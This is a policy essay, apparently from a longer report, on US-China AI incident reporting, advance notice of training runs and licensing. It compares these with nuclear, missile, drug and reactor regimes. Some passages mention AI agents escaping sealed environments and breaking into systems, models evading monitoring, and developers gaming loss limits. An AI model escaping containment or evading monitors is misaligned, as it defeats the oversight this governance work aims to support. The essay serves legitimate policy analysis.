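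Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends limiting the channel to technical information and keeping it in regular use between emergencies. Washington and Moscow kept their hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, in regular use by exchanging test messages every hour. Logogram also wants the channel to be voluntary, which would make it easier for the two governments to accept but would let each stay silent about its most embarrassing incidents.

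### What the 1986 nuclear convention did

States have already accepted a binding duty to warn each other about nuclear accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until that evening. By September, states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

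The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, "forthwith". It first gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then sends further details as they become available, including the likely cause, the expected course of events and the protective measures taken. Every member names a contact point that can send and receive messages at any hour.

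The US–China channel could copy most of the convention's terms. A government could then send a short message within hours, before it understood the cause, and correct it later. The duty to warn would also begin before any harm had crossed a border. But the convention sets no deadline in hours and no radiation level at which an accident becomes significant, so the state with the most to hide makes the first judgement about whether to report.

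Other countries can often detect a nuclear accident that a government has concealed, as the Swedes did, but even that may not be enough to make the government report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later concluded that it most probably came from the Mayak complex in Russia, but Russia denied that there had been an accident and no state ever reported one. An AI agent releases nothing into the air for other countries to detect, so an AI treaty would depend more heavily on auditors and whistleblowers. An agent can also reach any country within seconds, so a government can't always work out who "may be affected". The treaty should therefore require warnings to go to every member unless the victim is already known.

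The International Health Regulations are a better model for defining an incident. They require a country to notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it may well spread abroad, and it may well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. For AI, the criteria could be that the damage was serious, the developer did not foresee the behaviour, the model reached another country, and other developers' models might behave the same way. The Medicare breach did only minor damage, but it would probably have qualified by meeting the second and third criteria.

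### False alarms, silence and secrets

A duty to warn could send officials more false alarms than they can handle. When Anthropic searched its records for break-ins, it found one real case for every 2.3 million transcripts that the first scan flagged. No government could use a channel that included every flag, so the duty should begin only when a person, or a more careful second check, has found something credible. A low reporting threshold for capabilities also produces many warnings about models that never become dangerous. These can go into routine written reports, leaving the urgent channel for events that need a same-day response.

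Fear of blame is harder to deal with. A company that thinks only of its own costs will report an incident if the cost of reporting, R, is less than the probability of being found out, q, times the cost of being caught, P:

R < qP

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to report. If the company has an even chance of being caught, the fine alone gives it reason to report only when reporting would cost less than $500,000. Losing one contract could cost more than that. Being caught in a cover-up would also damage the company's reputation, which might cost it far more than the fine, but it may still not report if it thinks discovery is unlikely.

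Lawmakers can raise q by protecting staff who speak up. CSIS finds such protection in most of the rules it compares, though not in the RAISE Act. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further by letting worried engineers stay anonymous and speak through a representative, under a procedure that must resolve the concern as well as record it. Lawmakers can also lower R. In the United States, pilots who report their own accidental mistakes to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Lawmakers could give AI developers similar protection for promptly reporting near misses, provided it did not cover recklessness or stop victims from claiming damages.

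States respond to the same incentives, and other states can make them worse by punishing those that give warnings. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travel from southern Africa within days. A government that expects sanctions or new export controls after an honest AI warning will hesitate to give one. Treaty members could promise not to use a warning as the sole ground for trade measures, though this promise would be hard to enforce.

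Warnings can also show rivals how advanced the leading models are. Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting METR's evidence, and the concern is reasonable, since details of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor speed up its own. Even a bare announcement that a model has crossed a threshold shows rivals that it can be done, and could encourage them to hurry. A treaty could reduce this risk by splitting the report. Other members would learn which threshold the model had crossed and what precautions the developer was taking, but only the developer's own government and an evaluator trusted by the other members would see the evidence. Rival governments would first have to agree on the evaluator, and China might not accept METR, an American organisation.

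Incident reports usually reveal much less about how a developer trains its models than warnings about capabilities do. A developer can report that an agent has escaped, which systems it entered and how to block it without giving away much about the model's training. The recipient can also check much of the report on its own computers, while a capability warning is harder to verify. Incidents are therefore a more promising place for the United States and China to begin than capability thresholds.

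## What would advance notice of a training run involve?

Developers can warn others about a model's abilities only after it has been at least partly trained. Advance notice would reach other states before a large run starts, giving them time to ask questions or strengthen their defences, but no veto. The United States had a rule like this for about a year, and the European Union has one now. Companies had to report to a single authority under the US rule, as they do under the EU one. The best evidence on notices between rival states comes from agreements on missile launches and military exercises.

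### The American reporting rule of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order (Federal Register, 2023) also required companies to describe how they protected the training process and the model weights, and to share the results of their red-team tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

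The department began with a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent reporting routine in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the department if it planned a run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months. Officials would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees.

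Notices would have been due on 15 April and 15 July, so a company that decided on 20 April to do a run and started it in June could have reported it weeks after the start. A better rule would require an extra notice for any run missing from the last report.

Outsiders know little about what companies reported. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had told the department about their test results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The statement does not give the number or size of the planned runs, and there is no public evidence that officials acted on any notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The quarterly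 reporting rule never took effect.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. LawAI, the institute that published Baker's post, points out that officials had mostly used this power for one-off surveys, so an indefinite duty to report was unusual. The duty was also easy to abolish. A government that promised notices to other states would do better to put the duty in a statute, which a new president could not cancel on the first day in office.

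### When does the European clock start?

The EU AI Act's two-week period for notifying the Commission starts when a model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, when "it becomes known that it will be met".

In the European Commission's view, planned training counts. The Commission reasons in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that companies set aside computing power before a large run, so they can estimate the total before they start. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the company must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's development. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

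However, the Act sets no minimum time between the notice and the start of the run. A company that finished its estimate on 1 March and began training on 3 March could notify the Commission on 15 March, 12 days into the run. The Commission might object that this was not "without delay", but the notice would meet the two-week limit.

The notice also requires little information. The developer must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it reached that figure. It need not say where or when the run will take place, what it expects the model to be able to do, or how it will guard the weights. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so a company that predicted 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and sent no notice could end up at 1.04 × 10²⁵ even with a careful estimate. It would have to notify the Commission as soon as it realized that it would cross the threshold.

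Under the guidelines, developers must count the computation used to generate private training data, even data they later throw away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which they distil the new one. The last exclusion leaves the distillation loophole open, although the developer might already have had to give notice of the larger model.

Finally, a model that never goes on the European market, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, might never require a notice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows this gap a little by counting some internal uses as placing a model on the market, if they are essential to a product or service for other people.

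### A draft treaty that asks for more

The most demanding reporting clause is in a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the member state would have to send an international agency all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data.

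These runs are tiny by the standards of the leading companies. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about three days. Many universities and start-ups would therefore have to file reports, and the agency would need far more staff than the American rule required.

The clause is also closer to approval than to notice. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend this period as often as it likes. It can also refuse a run if it gets too little access to the data, and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. An agency that can refuse a run needs to examine it closely, which explains the demand for code. States that only wanted notice would not need the code, and collecting it would put every developer's most valuable methods in one place, where spies could look for them.

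Two other details would suit a pure notice regime. The agency and the developer would agree in advance on small changes the developer could make during training, so engineers would not need a new decision for each adjustment. The agency would also keep reports confidential from the other members unless it found a violation.

### What missile and exercise notices achieved

In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching any long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. It goes through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in the two capitals that are staffed day and night. The agreement does not limit the number or type of missiles either side may test.

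Advance notice of missile launches helped because both sides feared that a test would be mistaken for an attack. A radar operator who sees an unexpected missile may have only minutes to decide whether an attack has begun, and the country that launched it could suffer retaliation for a harmless test. Each side therefore gains from sending notices as well as from receiving them.

This common interest has outlasted much of the rest of arms control. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to give launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, it alerted Washington shortly before firing a new missile at Ukraine, although the agreement requires notice only for longer-range missiles.

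A notice helps only if it reaches the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message on to the crews.

The Vienna Document, which the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) first adopted in 1990, covers military exercises. States must give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and must specify its purpose, dates, area and forces. Each November, they also exchange calendars of the exercises they plan for the next year. If a state sees unusual military activity, it can ask for an explanation and should get a reply within 48 hours. The document puts some limits on the largest exercises, but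 most may go ahead once the state has given notice.

States reached these terms gradually. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 provided for 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. An agreement in Stockholm in 1986 extended the notice to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, and the threshold fell to 9,000 in 1992.

For years the notices made large troop movements routine and predictable, but Russia later exploited two weaknesses. The first was an exception for surprise exercises, which lets a state wait until the troops start moving to give notice, provided the troops themselves had no warning. Russia held a huge surprise exercise in February 2014, just before it seized Crimea. The second was that states only have to invite foreign observers to exercises of at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, while Western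 governments estimated several times as many. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document to demand an explanation for the Russian forces near its border. Russia did not answer in time, and invaded less than two weeks later.

The notices could not stop a government that had decided on war, but Russia's silence was still informative because other states knew what a normal reply looked like. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of the AI rules.

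| Rule | What triggers notice | Time allowed | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 | Planned run above 10²⁶ operations | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Actual or expected compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks after the developer knows | European Commission |
| Draft treaty | Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 days before the start, which the agency can extend | International agency |
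| 1988 agreement | Launch of any long-range ballistic missile | 24 hours before | The other country |
| Vienna Document | Exercise with 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days before | All participating states |

### Does the comparison hold for training runs?

Satellites detect a missile soon after it takes off, so the other side knows almost at once if a state launches one without notice. A training run is much easier to hide, because it is hard to tell from the air whether a data centre's chips are training a model or running one for customers. A notice regime for AI would therefore need other ways to detect undeclared runs, such as inspections.

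Notices would have some value even before those methods were ready. A company that concealed a run would have to keep many engineers quiet for months, and if it later released the model, regulators could ask why they had not been notified. In the EU, the Commission can already fine a developer that fails to give required notice. But a state that secretly trained a model for its own intelligence agencies would be much less likely to be discovered.

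A launch also happens at one moment, while developers now train their models in many stages and keep changing them after release. The European Commission treats the start of the large pre-training run as the beginning of a model's life. Smaller experiments before it do not count, and everything the same developer does to the model afterwards adds to one running total of compute. That gives the notice a clear starting point, but Article 52 has no second trigger, so a developer that gave notice at 10²⁵ FLOP could later use ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning without having to give notice again.

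A treaty could require a new notice before each doubling of a model's total training compute. A model that grew from below 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would then need four notices, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶. Drafters would also need to exempt people who make small changes to somebody else's model. The EU's guidelines count someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

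States could avoid the question of when a run starts by asking for something else, for example a yearly compute plan similar to the Vienna Document's calendars. Each developer would give the total compute it expects to use for training and the number of large runs it expects to carry out. A plan would reveal less about the timing of any one model than notice of each run would, and it would still be useful if developers merged all their runs into one continuous process. But it would soon go out of date, and it would not give other states a particular moment to discuss a dangerous model.

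Another option is notice by data centre. Biden's order covered clusters that could carry out 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The guidelines give a formula that links such a cluster to a training run:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the share of that speed the run achieves. For the cluster in the order, N × H is 10²⁰. If U is 40%, the cluster needs 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to carry out 10²⁶ operations. A government that knew about every cluster of this size would know who could cross the American threshold within a month.

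Data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so this notice would arrive early and others could check at least part of it. In a comment on the 2024 proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked for a registry of all large collections of advanced chips in the United States. The registry would show what a company could train, but not what it planned to train. Companies can also train one model across several sites. The order's definition covered only machines in a single data centre, but the 2024 proposal dropped that condition.

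The most serious difference from notice of a missile test is that notice of a training run may make rivals hurry. Nobody can build a missile in the 24 hours after hearing about a test, but if a company gave 60 days' notice of a four-month training run, its rivals would have six months to respond before the model was finished. They might start their own runs sooner or cut their safety tests short.

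The risk that a notice will start a race depends on what rivals already believe. Companies boast about their new data centres and their next models, so a notice often adds little. It could even calm a rival that had expected a larger run. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet force was tiny. A notice is most likely to cause a race when it reveals a surprisingly large run, which is also when other states have the most reason to want it.

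Drafters could reduce the danger by giving members only the rough size and date of a training run. They could also require every developer to report on the same days, as in the American proposal, so that none would have to reveal its plans first.

### What a notice clause could contain

The developer should have to give notice early enough for others to act on it. Suppose the recipients take ten days to study a notice, the developer takes 30 days to answer their questions, as in the American proposal, and states need two weeks to arrange a meeting. That makes 54 days, so 60 days would be a reasonable minimum for a new pre-training run. Later stages of training change too quickly for this, and two weeks might be enough for each further doubling. Urgent runs should not be exempt, because a company in a race would consider every run urgent.

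Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes what a developer might submit before a run if notice grew into a risk assessment: evidence of the model's expected abilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. With the basic facts about the run added, a full notice would contain:

- the planned compute and how the developer estimated it
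- the data centres and the expected start and end dates
- the abilities the developer expects, with forecast scores on agreed tests
- the security level for the weights
- the tests planned during training, and the results that would make the developer stop

The forecasts will sometimes be wrong because some abilities appear unexpectedly. They would still give states a benchmark, and a developer would have to send a warning if its model turned out far more capable than forecast.

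As with capability warnings, only the developer's own government would need the full notice. The short version for other members might give the country, the quarter when the run will start, the compute to within a factor of three and the security level. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could carry these notices. Each member would also have to name who needs to receive them, such as the agency that defends its computer networks, or they could fail to reach the right people, as Norway's did.

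A member that received a notice could ask for an explanation and get a reply within a fixed time, as under the Vienna Document, or call a meeting. It could ask the developer to use stronger security, or to give trusted defenders early access so they could fix software before the model's release. The developer could refuse all of this. Refusing would be embarrassing if other developers had agreed to the same request, but a company determined to go ahead could ignore that.

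Some companies will oppose even a weak duty to give notice because they expect it to become a strong one. Belfield's plan gives them some reason to, since it begins with notice, adds a risk assessment as models grow more dangerous, and may end with regulators approving each run. The 1988 agreement is evidence that such duties don't automatically expand, since after more than three decades neither country needs the other's permission to test a missile. A treaty would better protect companies from gradual expansion if it said that a notice gives no right to delay a run, and that states could add such a right only by amending the treaty.

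## Should a large training run need approval?

Requiring approval for a large training run moves the burden of proof to the developer. Under a notice rule, a developer may begin if it hears no objection, and a worried state has to persuade it to wait. Under an approval rule, the developer can't begin until it has persuaded the regulator. The difference matters most when the risks are poorly understood. If experts can't tell whether a planned model will be able to hack electricity companies, the run can go ahead under a notice rule but has to wait under an approval rule.

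### What could an applicant show?

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so an applicant would have to offer forecasts, and precautions in case they are wrong.

The most reliable forecasts concern a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Engineers train several small models of the same design, record the loss of each, and fit a curve to the results:

L = E + A / C^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute developers used. Developers choose A and α so that the curve fits the small models, then calculate L for the planned run. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

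Regulators care about dangerous abilities, though, and these are much harder to forecast. Suppose a hacking attack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete about 0.5% of its attacks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete about 61%. A modest error in a developer's forecast for single steps could therefore lead to a huge error in its forecast for the whole attack. A regulator should ask applicants for both forecasts, and for a comparison of their earlier forecasts with their models' actual results.

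Precautions are easier to judge before a training run than the model's later behaviour, because the developer can already have them in place. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a licence to develop could require enough security to prevent theft of the model, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. An inspector can check a data centre's security, for example, when the developer applies.

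The applicant could also submit a plan for stopping midway. Companies already save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing some of them for dangerous abilities. A regulator could use the checkpoints to grant permission in stages. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the first permission might cover training up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the second up to 3 × 10²⁵ and the third the rest. At each later stage, the developer would only have to predict the effect of roughly tripling the compute, and could base the prediction on the model itself instead of smaller related models. The plan should name in advance the test results that would end the run, because a company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars will tend to find reasons to continue.

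Pausing training for tests is expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a one-week pause costs about $34 million. The developer could instead keep training during the tests, provided it agreed to delete the newer copies of the model if the results were bad.

### Who would give permission?

Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. The first resembles the approval a company needs before selling a drug. They consider adding the second because thieves can steal a model before release and developers use models internally. They cite two American precedents for controlling development. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

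In 2023 they thought that licensing might burden developers more than the risks of the models then available justified. They reserved it for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not adequately control. Their examples of dangerous abilities included hacking that could cause catastrophic harm. AISI's tests now support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for two models, so the first condition is much closer to being met. It is still unclear whether lighter rules could adequately control such activities, since few of those rules have been in force for long.

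A national licence doesn't bind foreign developers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries, leaving each country to license and inspect its own companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The model draws on civil aviation and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering so that banks elsewhere deal with them more cautiously.

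Trager and colleagues add the option of revoking a country's own certificate if it fails to enforce the trade bans, which would make enforcement harder to avoid. Governments would then have to act together to excuse a rule-breaker, rather than to punish one as they usually do. The import ban looks weaker than the chip controls, because a customs officer can't tell from inspecting a washing machine whether an uncertified country's AI wrote its software.

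Belfield's plan moves in steps from notice to risk assessment to prior approval. An international agency would harmonize and monitor national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs. That would reduce the number of applicants but make the governments involved both developers and regulators.

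Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a "conditional" treaty in 2025. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. It is sensible to base that decision on evidence about the actual model, but an auditor who arrives after the run has started can't undo a theft that has already happened.

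In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI, an institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could go on using existing models. No developer could get a licence for a larger run, even with better evidence about that run, because Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until development can proceed without catastrophic risk.

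The designs differ most in how much power they give to foreigners:

| Design | Who decides on a particular run | What other states can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | National regulator | Nothing |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulator | Withhold certification from the whole country and restrict trade |
| Belfield | National regulator | Withhold certification and chips |
| Conditional treaty | Network of safety institutes | Help to oversee audits and pause development |
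| Scher and colleagues | Nobody, since the ban has no exceptions for individual runs | Check that the ban holds |

### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed something between a licence and a ban. In September 2026, he wrote that he hoped developers would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that companies should use perplexity to compare their models.

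Perplexity is another way to express the loss. Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a better predictor would score lower. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers commit to staying behind a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read models' written reasoning.

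On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman also argue that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind others. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sealed environment. Even so, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*).

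As with a licence, the developer would have the burden of proof, but the rule would affect only developers that had reached the limit, so a company far behind the leaders could train freely. Constantin points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Until somebody settles these questions, each company would decide whether its own safeguards were adequate. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body could judge the safeguards instead, but it would need access to the evidence and the legal power to refuse approval.

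### Does perplexity measure the right thing?

One advantage of basing an approval rule on perplexity is that developers can forecast it, so they can work out before a run whether the model is likely to cross the limit.

Comparing models from different companies takes more care, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict equally well, each scoring 0.96 per word, but the first company's software splits the average word into 1.2 tokens and the second's splits it into 1.6. The first model then scores 0.80 per token and the second scores 0.60, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit would stop Anthropic first. Testers could remove this effect by scoring each model per character. They would also have to test every model on the same text and keep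 that text secret so that nobody could train on it.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives the details.

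Loss measures only pre-training, so it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's general measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training, but that pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

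The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could cheat by adjusting training so that a model's loss looked worse while its useful abilities stayed the same. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that deliberately worsening the loss would be simple. The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

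Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as among the leading open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that held everywhere, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold for closed models, and companies under a limit would probably put more effort into post-training than they do now.

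Kaplan would therefore also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work with a proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. For a period after finishing a new model, a company would not build stronger ones using internal models that advance the frontier. This would address a danger that no licence for a single run can, since the model would already exist.

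Kaplan also says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. If American law had required a licence only above that threshold, Anthropic could have trained these models without one. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI development, so a limit on a company's total compute might work better than a licence for each very large run. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers such caps to any limit on model capability.

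Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that researchers would also keep finding better training methods while everybody waited at a limit. If Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is right, the first run after a one-year wait could achieve what would previously have taken ten times the compute. Regulators could reduce this jump by setting the next limit only slightly above the last one. Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested avoiding large jumps in ability between generations of models.

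### What drug and reactor approval caught and cost

American drug law once worked like a notice rule. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. At least 17 of them were born in the United States, where the company had distributed the drug to about 20,000 patients in trials that needed no permission.

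Frances Kelsey first asked whether thalidomide caused nerve damage, and the decisive evidence that it caused birth defects came from other countries, so the delay in approving the drug protected Americans at least as much as the review did. An AI regulator could not count on evidence from elsewhere, because if every leading developer is waiting at the same limit, nobody is producing evidence about the next model.

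Congress changed the law in 1962, and a company now needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug and has to apply before testing it on people. A trial, though, may begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts it on hold. A treaty could treat training runs the same way, allowing a run to begin after a set period unless the regulator refused. Like CAISI's deadline in OpenAI's blueprint, this would protect people only if the regulator had enough staff.

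Approval doesn't guarantee safety. In 2006, British regulators approved the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412, and six healthy men suffered organ failure within hours of receiving a five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. AI regulators may likewise misjudge a large model if they rely on tests of smaller ones. After the TGN1412 trial, doctors running such trials began treating one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next. Testing an early checkpoint before permitting the rest of a training run applies the same idea.

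The harm from waiting is harder to see, because nobody can name the patients whom an earlier approval would have saved. Philipson and colleagues estimated it in 2008 by studying a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. They found that faster reviews saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The result suggests that the FDA had been too slow, and that more reviewers could fix much of the problem without weaker standards. AI regulators could charge similar fees.

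Reactor licensing has also caught serious faults. In November 1982, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) halted safety-related work at the nearly finished Zimmer plant in Ohio because of quality-control failures, and the owners later converted it to burn coal. But the NRC had licensed the Three Mile Island reactor that partly melted down in 1979, three months after it began commercial operation. A valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at another plant in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the Three Mile Island operators. A good system of incident reports would have done more than licensing to prevent the accident.

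Getting a reactor approved can take years. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million on its first application, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the design in January 2023, six years after the company applied. The review of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia lasted from 2008 to 2012, but the first did not begin commercial operation until 2023, so construction caused far more of the delay than licensing did. Delay can also cause deaths if utilities burn coal in the meantime. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels.

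A four-year review would be too slow for a training run, because the planned model would be out of date before training began. AI regulators would have to decide within weeks, on weaker evidence than the FDA or the NRC normally has.

Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm the review prevents. Let p be the chance that a proposed run would lead to a disaster, s the chance that the review would catch it, W the harm, and D the cost of delaying each run. Ignoring harmless runs that the regulator refuses by mistake, approval is worthwhile when

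p × s × W > D

If one run in a hundred is dangerous and the review catches half of those, approval is worthwhile only if a disaster would do more than 200 times as much harm as a delay. If a delay costs society $1 billion, the disaster would have to cost more than $200 billion, which supports limiting licences to catastrophic dangers. Weak forecasts are also a serious objection, because if reviewers catch only one dangerous run in 20, the threshold rises to $2 trillion. The best reply available is the staged permission described above, since reviewers can learn more from a real checkpoint than from any forecast.

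### Would licences protect the leading companies?

Some contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models would be among the first to need licences. Critics can reasonably ask whether large companies want rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. An application costing $10 million would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run and 10% to a $100 million one. Waiting for approval would also hurt a start-up more, because it has no older products to sell in the meantime.

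Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggest subsidies for smaller applicants. They also worry that regulators may know less than the companies they supervise. Their remedies include independent experts and a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry. These measures would help, but the simplest protection is to require licences in few cases.

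A common limit of the kind Altman and Brockman want stops the leading companies first and lets everybody else catch up. That is fairer to start-ups, but it gives a leading company a strong reason to argue that its latest model is still below the limit.

### Rival states and secret projects

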